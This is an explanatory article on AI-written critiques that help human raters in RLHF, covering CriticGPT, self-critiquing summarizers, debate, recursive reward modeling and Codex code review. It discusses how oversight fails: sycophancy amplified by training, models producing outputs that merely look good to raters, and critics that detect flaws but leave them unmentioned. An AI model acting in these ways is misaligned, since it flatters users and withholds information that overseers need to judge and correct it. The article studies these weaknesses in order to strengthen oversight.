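# AI-written critiques shown to human raters, and whether they make ratings better informed

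## How human ratings train AI systems, and why raters are given help

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of an AI system's output to train that system. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. People called raters score a model's answers or pick the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of current AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and reports that all the leading laboratories use it.

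RLHF works only as well as raters can judge answers, and judging gets harder as answers get longer and more technical. Researchers at AI companies have therefore experimented with giving raters help from another model before they decide. The help may be sources, an explanation, a proposed verdict, or a critique, which is a written comment naming specific flaws in an answer. A model that writes critiques is called a critic model. A rating is assisted if the rater saw any such help first, and unassisted otherwise.

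### From ratings to a training target

The practical case for RLHF is that judging an answer is usually quicker and easier than writing a good one. Comparisons also show the developer which of two attempts is better, and a single example answer cannot provide that information.

To turn comparisons into a training signal, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the procedure. The reward model gives every answer a number, r. The predicted probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

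P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the two numbers are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A's number is higher by about 1.39, the prediction is 80%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices.

The second stage trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the idealized case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly the developer pushes for high reward. High-reward answers become more common and low-reward answers rarer, and a larger β strengthens both effects. A model's training target is the set of judgments it in effect learns to satisfy. In RLHF, the target is whatever the raters' choices reward, which may differ from what the raters care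 about.

### A file check that looks safe

In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function in the programming language Python that takes a file path and opens the file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". It answered with a short, neatly commented function that converts the path to its full form, then uses Python's `startswith()` to test whether the result begins with the text "/safedir". If it does not, the function raises an error.

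This reads like a direct translation of the request, but it is insecure. The function checks whether the path starts with the characters "/safedir", without checking that the directory name ends there, so it also opens "/safedir_old/passwords.txt". It is also vulnerable to symbolic links, or symlinks, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location. A link inside "/safedir" can lead anywhere on the machine, but the function checks only the link's own address.

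*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) prints this function beside a critique by CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI built from GPT-4. The critique quotes the offending line and calls the test insecure: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." It recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths directory by directory, or a more robust method. The critique is right about both vulnerabilities, but `os.path.commonpath` fixes only the one involving similar directory names. It doesn't protect against symlinks unless the code first works out where they lead. A rater who took the advice as complete would approve a repaired version that users could still exploit with symlinks.

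Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of unassisted raters prefer the insecure function, A, to a longer, clumsier function that is safe, B. The reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in A's favor. If the language model originally wrote the two kinds equally often, training with β = 2 leaves it writing the insecure kind about 94% of the time. Now suppose that the raters see the critique and only 10% prefer A, with everything else unchanged. The gap becomes −2.2, and the same training leaves the model writing the insecure kind about 1.2% of the time.

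In this illustration, the raters preferred the function because it was tidy, and the tidy function also had a security hole. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, the trait tends to occur with high reward (strictly, when its covariance with e^(βr) is positive). A flaw that raters overlook therefore stays about as common as before if it is unrelated to anything they like, and becomes more common if it tends to appear with something they do like. If the starting model never produces the flaw, this mechanism can't introduce it.

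Human ratings can favor qualities that don't make a response better. The most studied is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Earlier work reviewed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favor of agreement were common and shifted behavior in every configuration they tried. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety research plans, note that reward models also favor longer responses. They suggest that raters who are tired or cannot evaluate the content may treat length as a sign of quality. Raters also overlook mistakes. CriticGPT found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training answers that raters had marked "flawless".

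Developers also have signals other than human ratings. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers AI feedback, in which a model does the rating, and verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a software test. Neither removes the need for human judgment here. A test suite catches the "/safedir" hole only if whoever wrote the tests thought of a directory called "/safedir_old". Developers use human input to train AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of assisted fact-checking.

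### Where the idea of helping raters came from

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described a problem they called scalable oversight, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarizes as using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. The designers care how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but during training they can rely only on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can do well on those by hiding the mess.

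Two proposals from 2018 addressed raters' limited ability as well as their limited time. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observed that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect, and imagined training a system both to give answers and to point out flaws in them. Because the reported flaw may itself be mistaken, and so may the reply to it, they extended the idea to a debate in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and each trains to win. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who saw only the passport objection would have chosen wrongly, even though the objection was true and relevant.

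"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can only check finished answers is limited to the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to verify once someone supplies them. With perfect play on both sides, debate lets the same judge solve problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. Whether real debates have this power depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

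The other proposal, recursive reward modeling, comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues. A user trains a simple agent through ordinary feedback. That agent helps the user evaluate a more capable one, which in turn helps evaluate the next. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would not have time to read every draft in full, so helper agents would summarize the plot, trace the characters' development and check the grammar. The scheme requires each helper's job to be simpler than the job it helps evaluate. The paper leaves open whether mistakes grow as they pass from one agent to the next.

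OpenAI turned the idea into experiments on critiques. Its paper *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) took debate and recursive reward modeling as its starting point. It was motivated by the concern that models may learn to produce outputs that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically miss. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was beginning to build critic models into its raters' process for comparing answers. The extent of that change is not public. As of October 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits*, there was no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Most of the evidence on assisted ratings therefore comes from experiments.

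### Forms of help, from least to most directive

Help for raters ranges from leaving them nearly all the thinking to leaving them almost none. Jain and colleagues varied what their assistant displayed, and described search results and quoted evidence as less "leading" than labels and confidence scores. They did not test critiques, which fit somewhere in the middle because a critique identifies a fault but leaves the overall rating to the rater. The table applies this scale to the "/safedir" function.

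| Form of help | What the rater might see | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Links to pages about checking file paths in Python | Read them and discover the problem |
| Selected evidence | A quoted passage explaining that `startswith()` compares text | Connect the passage to this code |
| Critique | A comment on symlinks and similar directory names | Check that the flaw is real and decide how much it matters |
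| Reasoning | A walk through each requirement of the task, with an explanation of which ones the function fails | Check the steps |
| Verdict | "Insecure" | Accept or reject it |
| Verdict with confidence | "Insecure, high confidence (90%)" | Accept or reject it, with a number to lean on |

The order is rough because developers can combine the forms of help, and a critique's place in it depends on how they use it. For example, showing raters four severe comments on one answer and none on the other amounts to giving them a verdict, however the comments are labeled.

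### Informed judgment and idealization

The case for giving raters help rests on a distinction between what a rater judges and what the same rater would judge under better conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) illustrates it with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, since he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was. Replacing a person's actual judgment with the one they would make under better conditions is called idealization. Fred's case corrects only one fact, but philosophers of well-being have long used larger idealizations. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes the influential view that a person's good depends on what they would want if fully informed about their options. Its example is a woman desperate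 to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. A rater's informed judgment is what that rater would judge with the relevant facts, adequate time and sound reasoning.

Yudkowsky ranks idealized judgments by their distance from the person's actual decision. A short-distance conclusion is one the person would readily accept if someone explained it. A medium-distance conclusion would take extended education and argument. A long-distance conclusion is one the person would reach after learning far more, thinking much longer and becoming more like the person they wish to be, and it may be incomprehensible to them today. A critique of the "/safedir" function seems to sit at the short end, because it supplies a missing fact without changing the rater's values, and a programmer who reads about "/safedir_old" can see the point at once. Few people would defend the unassisted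 rater's rating, though philosophers dispute why idealized judgments should carry authority at all.

Google DeepMind's stated goal is much more ambitious. Shah and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for methods that use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. The aim is feedback on an AI output as good as a human could give if they understood all the reasons why the system produced it and could reflect without limit on the correct decision. This would require knowing the system's reasons as well as facts about the world, and no rating session allows unlimited reflection. Shah and colleagues propose to approach this standard by having AI systems point out flaws for a human to judge. Their example is a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second system could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly decide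 whether those lines defeat the contract's purpose.

This division of labor, in which the machine searches and the person decides, assumes that the person can check what the machine reports. The check takes seconds for the "/safedir" function, but a claim about an obscure software library is harder to verify, and a rater who can't verify it has to rely on the critic's word. McAleese and colleagues warn that hallucinated bugs, which are flaws a critic reports that do not exist, could lead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided. Even accurate reports can mislead if the critic finds a flaw in one function and misses a worse one in the function it is being compared with. The reward model learns from the resulting rating either way, and assistance may make raters better informed or only change their biases.

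## How critic models are trained and how many more errors they expose

CriticGPT, the model that wrote the "/safedir" critique, followed an earlier OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Raters who saw the earlier model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT with RLHF to critique code written by ChatGPT. The experiments also showed that critics that find more real flaws report more false ones, and that a model can detect a flaw without pointing it out.

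### Learning from human-written critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is the research behind OpenAI's 2022 announcement about critiques. The basic task was to summarize what a short text says about one topic. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles (mostly news). The raters, hourly contractors hired by OpenAI, wrote the questions and example summaries and later judged summaries written by models.

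The researchers then defined more tasks around each summary and trained one model on all of them. In one example, the question is about the setting of a story. The narrator serves a quiet king who does all the work himself, and thanks him at the end, calling him "Minecraft Steve", a video game character.

| Task | What the model produces in this example |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom, and the king is its main character |
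| Judge whether the answer has a flaw | Yes |
| Critique the answer | It should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge whether the critique is valid and helpful | Yes |
| Refine the answer in light of the critique | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |

OpenAI collected the training examples in rounds. Raters first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. Raters then scored each of that model's summaries from 1 to 7 and wrote a separate critique for each flaw, often with a corrected summary. After more training, the model also wrote critiques, and raters marked the helpful ones. The final training data for topic summaries included about 15,000 human-written critiques and 42,000 judgments of model-written ones.

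The same model learned both to summarize and to critique, so the critic had whatever information the summarizer had about its own mistakes. But it was trained only by imitation, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that it is therefore unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written. Its critiques can point out what a careful colleague would notice, but probably little more.

The yes-or-no tasks also yield a score, which for helpfulness is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), where P is the probability that the model assigns to each reply. One randomly chosen example is a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights that misspells "principles" as "principals". The model wrote five critiques, all about the spelling. Two proposed wrong corrections, adding an "l" and adding an "a", and scored 0.13 and 0.15. The three correct ones scored between 0.58 and 0.73. Here the score separated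 true critiques from false ones, but none of the five addressed whether the summary represented Pompeo's views accurately.

### What raters found with the critic's help

For the main experiment, the researchers prepared three summaries for each question. Their best model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one in good faith and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. One rater reviewed each summary without critiques, and another reviewed it with up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by helpfulness score. Raters had no time limit and listed every flaw they could find. Those shown critiques could click one to adopt it as their own.

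Raters found more flaws in all three kinds of summary when they were shown AI-written critiques. Unassisted raters criticized 54% of model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted raters criticized 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but raters also found more major and critical ones.

Most of the flaws that assisted raters listed came from the model, and the raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters wrote. Since the total rose by only about half, assisted raters must have written far fewer critiques of their own, so some of the model's suggestions replaced work they would otherwise have done.

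The critiques did not add to raters' time overall. In an earlier trial, raters without assistance found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes. With four critiques they found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and with eight they found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes.

A rater who believes a mistaken critique will also list more flaws, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean the rater is better informed. The deliberately misleading summaries allow a better test because the person who planted the flaw knows what it is. In one example, the question was what happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990, and the misleading summary gave the wrong answer that Israeli soldiers came to take Yafa's mother. The model's critique correctly objected that they had taken Yafa's father. A former colleague of the OpenAI team discussed this example on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and considered planted flaws the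 cleanest evaluation in the study.

Unassisted raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time and assisted raters 45%, each with a margin of about five percentage points. That is an increase of two thirds, although Saunders and colleagues put it at 50% in their summary. The people who had planted the flaws also judged the raters' other critiques. They accepted 73% from unassisted raters and 71% from assisted raters, so assisted raters' critiques were about as likely to be valid.

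However, assisted raters also submitted more invalid critiques, which can still lower a rating. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the acceptance rates imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Summaries were an easy test case, taking raters at most about ten minutes each to evaluate. Raters found the critic's comments less helpful on average than human-written ones, and the critic seems to have helped mainly by making raters more thorough. The same former colleague called the results a promising sign but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work for alignment in practice.

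The results for larger models gave some grounds for optimism. Their summaries were harder to fault. Raters found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the weakest. But the larger models' ability to criticize their own summaries improved even faster. Larger models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, though asking for eight rewrites and choosing the best worked about as well, possibly better. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the critiquing trend was a law, and they did not know whether it would continue if both the answering model and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

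### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues kept the basic format, in which a critic receives a question and an answer and writes a critique. They replaced summarization tasks with real requests for Python code, used much larger models from the GPT-4 family, and trained the critic by reinforcement learning. Their contractors, who came from the pool of raters who trained ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

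Training the critic started with contractors inserting bugs into good answers. In the researchers' example, ChatGPT has written a function that returns a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changes one expression to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but puts the same list in all n places, so adding an item to one adds it to all. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

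To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers gave contractors an existing critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models and one was the contractor's own description of the bug. For each, the contractor answered on a seven-point scale whether it:

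- caught the inserted bug
- missed any other clear and severe problem
- contained a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint
- contained a fake problem, which is a hallucinated flaw
- was concise

The contractor also gave each critique an overall rating. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and RLHF then proceeded as it does for ChatGPT, with critiques in place of answers.

Inserting a bug makes the comparisons more reliable because the contractor then knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. A contractor who judges critiques of ordinary code does not know what is wrong with it. They may prefer the better-written critique, fail to notice that every critique missed the worst bug, or be unable to check an obscure claim. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little.

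The data supported this reasoning. Contractors agreed with each other far more about whether a critique caught the inserted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did much worse in automated evaluations, probably because the less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

However, inserted bugs differ from the errors models make by themselves, and tend to be harder to spot and more severe. Before the search step described below, the trained critic had learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, including some that ChatGPT makes in practice.

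Later researchers have also found that reinforcement learning usually produces better critics than imitation. *Critique-RL* (2025) has a critic comment on another model's reasoning and measures how often that model then answers correctly. On a model with about three billion parameters, its reinforcement learning method beat training on example critiques by an average of 7.1 percentage points across three datasets. But that experiment measured how much critiques help a model, and a human rater may need something different from them.

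### Thoroughness and hallucinated flaws

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT's claims more often right than those of ChatGPT prompted to write critiques, but it could also make CriticGPT's critiques less comprehensive on naturally occurring errors. The researchers therefore added a search that runs each time CriticGPT reviews an answer.

The search forces the critic to quote a passage from the answer and comment on it, and produces four versions of this opening. The two versions that the reward model scores highest go forward. The search then makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each, again in four versions, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That yields 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

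reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a bonus for length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critique with one comment has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique with four comments has a score of 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.1 and 0.8, and the search picks the short critique. If λ is 0.3, they are 1.3 and 1.6, and it picks the long one. The researchers can thus make the critic more or less talkative without retraining it. In their standard setting CriticGPT made about four comments per critique.

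McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. They compare this to the trade-off between precision, the share of a critic's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of real flaws that the critic finds.

CriticGPT's full review of the "/safedir" function is an example of what a longer critique adds. Besides the security hole, the review criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the request never mentioned writing to them. It also flagged that printing error messages might expose sensitive details. The researchers concede that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues.

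In another sample, a person had written functions to encrypt and decrypt a message. CriticGPT pointed out a real weakness in the code, which creates an authentication tag that would reveal tampering but then discards it. It also objected that the code imports the pycryptodome library as `Crypto` instead of its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`. But `Crypto` is the library's default name, although it can clash with an older library of the same name. The researchers say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify which. A rater who had never installed the library would probably find both complaints equally convincing.

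A newer model shows the same trade-off as CriticGPT between catching more errors and flagging more correct work. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a GPT-5.6 model review short Python functions written by a model from another company. Hidden tests determined which functions were defective. All of them had passed the tests that the reviewer could see, so the easiest bugs were already gone. A single review caught 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight independent reviews together caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Pooling twenty reviews from three groups of models raised these figures to 48.2% and 36.0%.

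The usefulness of those flags depends on how common defects are. If 100 of 1,000 functions were defective, eight readings at Dong's rates would flag 30 of them along with 144 correct functions, so only about 17% of the flags would be on defective code. The twenty pooled readings would flag 18 more defective functions, but also 180 more correct ones.

More capable models can catch more errors, raise fewer false alarms, or do both, without getting worse at either. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective functions than the GPT-5.6 model, while flagging almost the same share of correct functions. Dong also found that it may be unfair to count many of the missed defects against the reviewers, because two model raters judged that 44 of the 57 involved behavior that the written specification left open.

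McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance is best for rating, and they considered it too expensive to find out by collecting separate sets of ratings at different settings and training a system on each. The right setting also depends on who uses the critic. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI tunes the code reviewer it deploys for precision, while automatic checks during training can tolerate more false alarms. Raters fall between these two cases. Employers can pay them to read extra comments, but each false comment could mislead them, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its raters sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated flaws.

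### How CriticGPT performed against human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two collections of faulty code. One contained inserted bugs that they had kept out of training. The other contained natural errors, taken from answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. For each program, contractors could see a description of the known bug and compared critiques from different sources without knowing who or what had written them.

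| Critique | Compared with | Test set | How often contractors preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Contractor working alone | Inserted bugs | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT | Contractor working alone | Natural errors | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Contractor working alone | Natural errors | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT | ChatGPT | Natural errors | 62.7% |

CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to contractors writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that it is surely possible to find people who would beat the models.

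The test set of natural errors favors people, because a rater had already caught every error in it. The inserted bugs are closer to CriticGPT's training data, which favors the critic, though contractors designed many of them to escape earlier critics. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary ChatGPT errors, but it doesn't cover errors that no rater noticed.

Much of CriticGPT's skill came from its training as a critic. By a rough extrapolation, a model trained like ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch inserted bugs as often as CriticGPT did without the search.

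When contractors worked with CriticGPT, their review form already contained its critique. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted contractors.

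This division of labor limits what the team can achieve. Contractors make a critique more precise by removing false comments, but they can improve its recall only by finding problems the critic missed, which they seldom did when they had the critic's comments.

The researchers also looked for errors that raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT, without its search step, on a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

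The 24% and 6% rates come from different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques make raters four times as likely to notice a problem. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from re-rating "flawless" answers without that selection. Suppose that 1,000 answers include 60 that a second rater would mark down unaided. If CriticGPT flags 250 of the 1,000 and those include all 60, a rater without any critique would also mark down 24% of the flagged answers. The critic would then have been very useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but its explanations would have added nothing to the raters' judgment.

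The critic may have helped in both ways. To separate them, the researchers would need contractors to re-rate the same flagged answers with and without the critique. The 24% also depends on contractors agreeing with a critique they were shown, so it may include cases where they accepted a false claim.

### Choosing between two answers

Finding flaws is only part of a rater's job in RLHF. The reward model usually learns from raters' choices between answers, and both teams got disappointing results when they tested critiques on these choices.

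Saunders and colleagues started with comparisons. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted raters as correct and checked whether assistance brought one rater closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced small improvements that could have been noise. Assistance made comparisons faster, but measuring its effects on accuracy would have taken much more labeling, and the researchers switched to flaw-finding.

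The result with human-written critiques suggests that raters can use critiques well when the critiques are good enough. However, if unassisted raters tend to miss the same errors, a rater who notices those errors because of a critique will wrongly look less accurate against the five-rater standard.

McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard, the test suites for hard programming-competition problems, which show whether a solution works. They paired solutions that passed with solutions that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the one that passed without running the code. Showing contractors critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to their accuracy. Human accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

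The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had sampled many solutions to each problem to find convincing pairs, but the critic, an early model without the search step, wrote only one critique per solution. A current model with more computing time might do better. Still, the experiment shows that a critic can do well at catching bugs that people insert into short programs and yet give raters little help with a difficult choice.

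### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

A critic can also fail by leaving out a flaw. Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also explain why. They say a model "knows" about a flaw when its judgments of answers reflect that flaw.

To measure whether a model's critiques leave out information it has about flaws, researchers had it write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first method asks the model how likely each summary is to contain a flaw and keeps the one it considers less likely to. The second has the model write a critique of each summary, asks a person how valid and severe the critiques are, and keeps the summary with the less serious critique. If the first method picks better summaries, the model's judgment contains information missing from its critiques.

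On topic summaries, the model did pick better summaries when it judged them directly. The gap stayed about the same from the smallest models to the largest. OpenAI called narrowing it an important priority, particularly for supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information.

Results on artificial tasks with known answers were mixed. There was a similar gap on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than direct judgments on adding six-digit numbers and on a reading test. One reason critiques did better is that an automatic check, standing in for the person, confirms whether each critique is correct, while the model's direct judgment gets no such check.

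The gap can exist even if a model is not withholding a reason it could have given. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the writing style of a rater whose summaries tend to be flawed, and so correctly predict a flaw without having identified one. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain how.

If a model can produce a good answer but cannot explain why a worse one is worse, raters who depend on its critiques have no reason to prefer the good answer. RLHF then rewards answers whose flaws are hard to explain.

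McAleese and colleagues tried to repeat the measurement on code, using separate classifiers trained to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The classifier was evidently missing bugs that a critic could find, so it could not serve as a measure of everything the model knew. The researchers left the question open.

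Critics can have an advantage over direct judgment when human raters lack relevant knowledge. If no rater knows about a certain security vulnerability, a model trained to predict their yes-or-no ratings will learn to approve code that contains it. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, and a rater might then be able to confirm it.

Recent models also leave many flaws unmentioned when nobody asks about them. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. For example, one user wanted a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalog did not record type size. On average, the models' final answers pointed out the faulty premise 51.5% of the time, and the best model's did so 60.0% of the time. When they did point it out, they usually identified the cause correctly. These scores cover only the final answers,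 so they do not show whether a model noticed a fault it didn't mention.

Nobody had asked those models to look for flaws, which is a critic's only job, so a critic might well miss fewer. Developers are also trying to train models directly for disclosure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts.

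### The untested step from ratings to a better system

Neither OpenAI team tested whether training on assisted ratings produces a better answering model than training on unassisted ratings. Saunders and colleagues listed this as a next step. McAleese and colleagues said the ideal evaluation would compare code written by systems trained with and without critiques for the raters. Because this would be expensive, they instead assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better ratings, and that better ratings would lead to a better system.

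A more recent result shows that a critic can improve a model's training when correctness can be tested. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a coding model and a critic together, using the results of running the code. The critic predicted whether each program would pass its tests and wrote short diagnoses. The coding model did better on eight benchmarks than models trained without a critic or with an untrained one.

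This training involved no human raters, and it had a safeguard that RLHF usually lacks, since the coding model uses the critic's signal only when it matches the test results. When a question has no automatic test, a rater has to decide whether to believe the critic, and may be relying on it because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

McAleese and colleagues give a reason why their assumption might fail. Critics can remove some human biases but may introduce others, and "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance." Consistent biases matter because individual raters' careless mistakes tend to differ and partly cancel out with enough ratings, whereas a single critic can give every rater the same wrong impression. For example, CriticGPT tends to leave out errors that were rare among its inserted bugs, so raters who had come to expect it to find the problems could all overlook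 the same kinds of mistake.

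## AI critiques in everyday code review

Programmers now read AI-written critiques when they review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Colleagues comment on the change, and someone approves it or asks for revisions. Like CriticGPT's raters, these reviewers have to decide how far to believe a critique. They also have advantages that raters usually lack, because they know the project and will probably find out if the change breaks something.

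### Reviewing with the whole project in view

OpenAI's Codex is a coding agent, a system that writes and edits software largely by itself. Since September 2025 it has also reviewed other people's pull requests, using a model OpenAI trained for this task. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI designed CriticGPT for simpler tasks and that it was not suitable for this one. Most earlier review tools received only the diff, the list of lines a change adds and removes, with perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This makes reviews quick, but the model can't check how the change affects the rest of the program.

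Codex can search all of a project's files. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it also compares a code change's stated purpose with what the change does, and runs the code and its tests. When OpenAI gave these abilities to GPT-5, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further. Better information improved both precision and recall, whereas CriticGPT's search could find more flaws only by reporting more false ones.

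*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example of why the diff is often not enough to review a change. Suppose someone renames an internal notification, changing the last word from "completed" to "done". The change is one line long and the program still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. An experienced colleague might remember this, but a newcomer would have no reason to suspect it from the diff.

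In July 2026 OpenAI let teams write such knowledge into the repository as rules for Codex to apply. OpenAI's test set contained known violations and harmless changes that resembled them. With rules, Codex made 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. Overly broad rules easily produced noise, so Srikanth advises teams to write a few narrow ones. The improvement suggests that a critic can miss a lot when people know a relevant fact but haven't written it down.

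### A rule for when to comment

OpenAI accepts lower recall from Codex because, as Trębacz and colleagues argue, developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, and a tool that people bypass protects nobody. They want Codex to make comments that maximize

P(right) × cost saved − checking cost − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented figures, that catching a problem now saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 70% chance of being right saves an average of 0.7 × 60 − 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 27.5 minutes. One with a 20% chance loses an average of 10 minutes (0.2 × 60 − 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −10), so Codex should not post it. A comment breaks even when it has a one-in-three chance of being right.

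That threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the problem would take up 600 minutes later, a comment is worth showing at a probability of about 4%. If it would take up only 5, showing the comment wastes 5 minutes overall even when it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues accept that some correct comments are not worth making, and give the example of pointing out a typo in somebody's personal research notes. On GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code, OpenAI has Codex flag only issues in the two highest priority classes, P0 and P1. Teams can give it instructions that change what it flags.

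The formula assigns a value of zero to making no comment, whether the code is sound or Codex has found a possible problem that falls below the threshold. The code's author can't tell which is the case. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Tuning a critic for precision increases this risk because it produces more clean reviews.

A critic that follows the rule would also leave out real flaws that are slow to confirm, unless their consequences were large. If checking takes 60 minutes instead of 10, the comment with a 70% chance of being right is worth −22.5 minutes.

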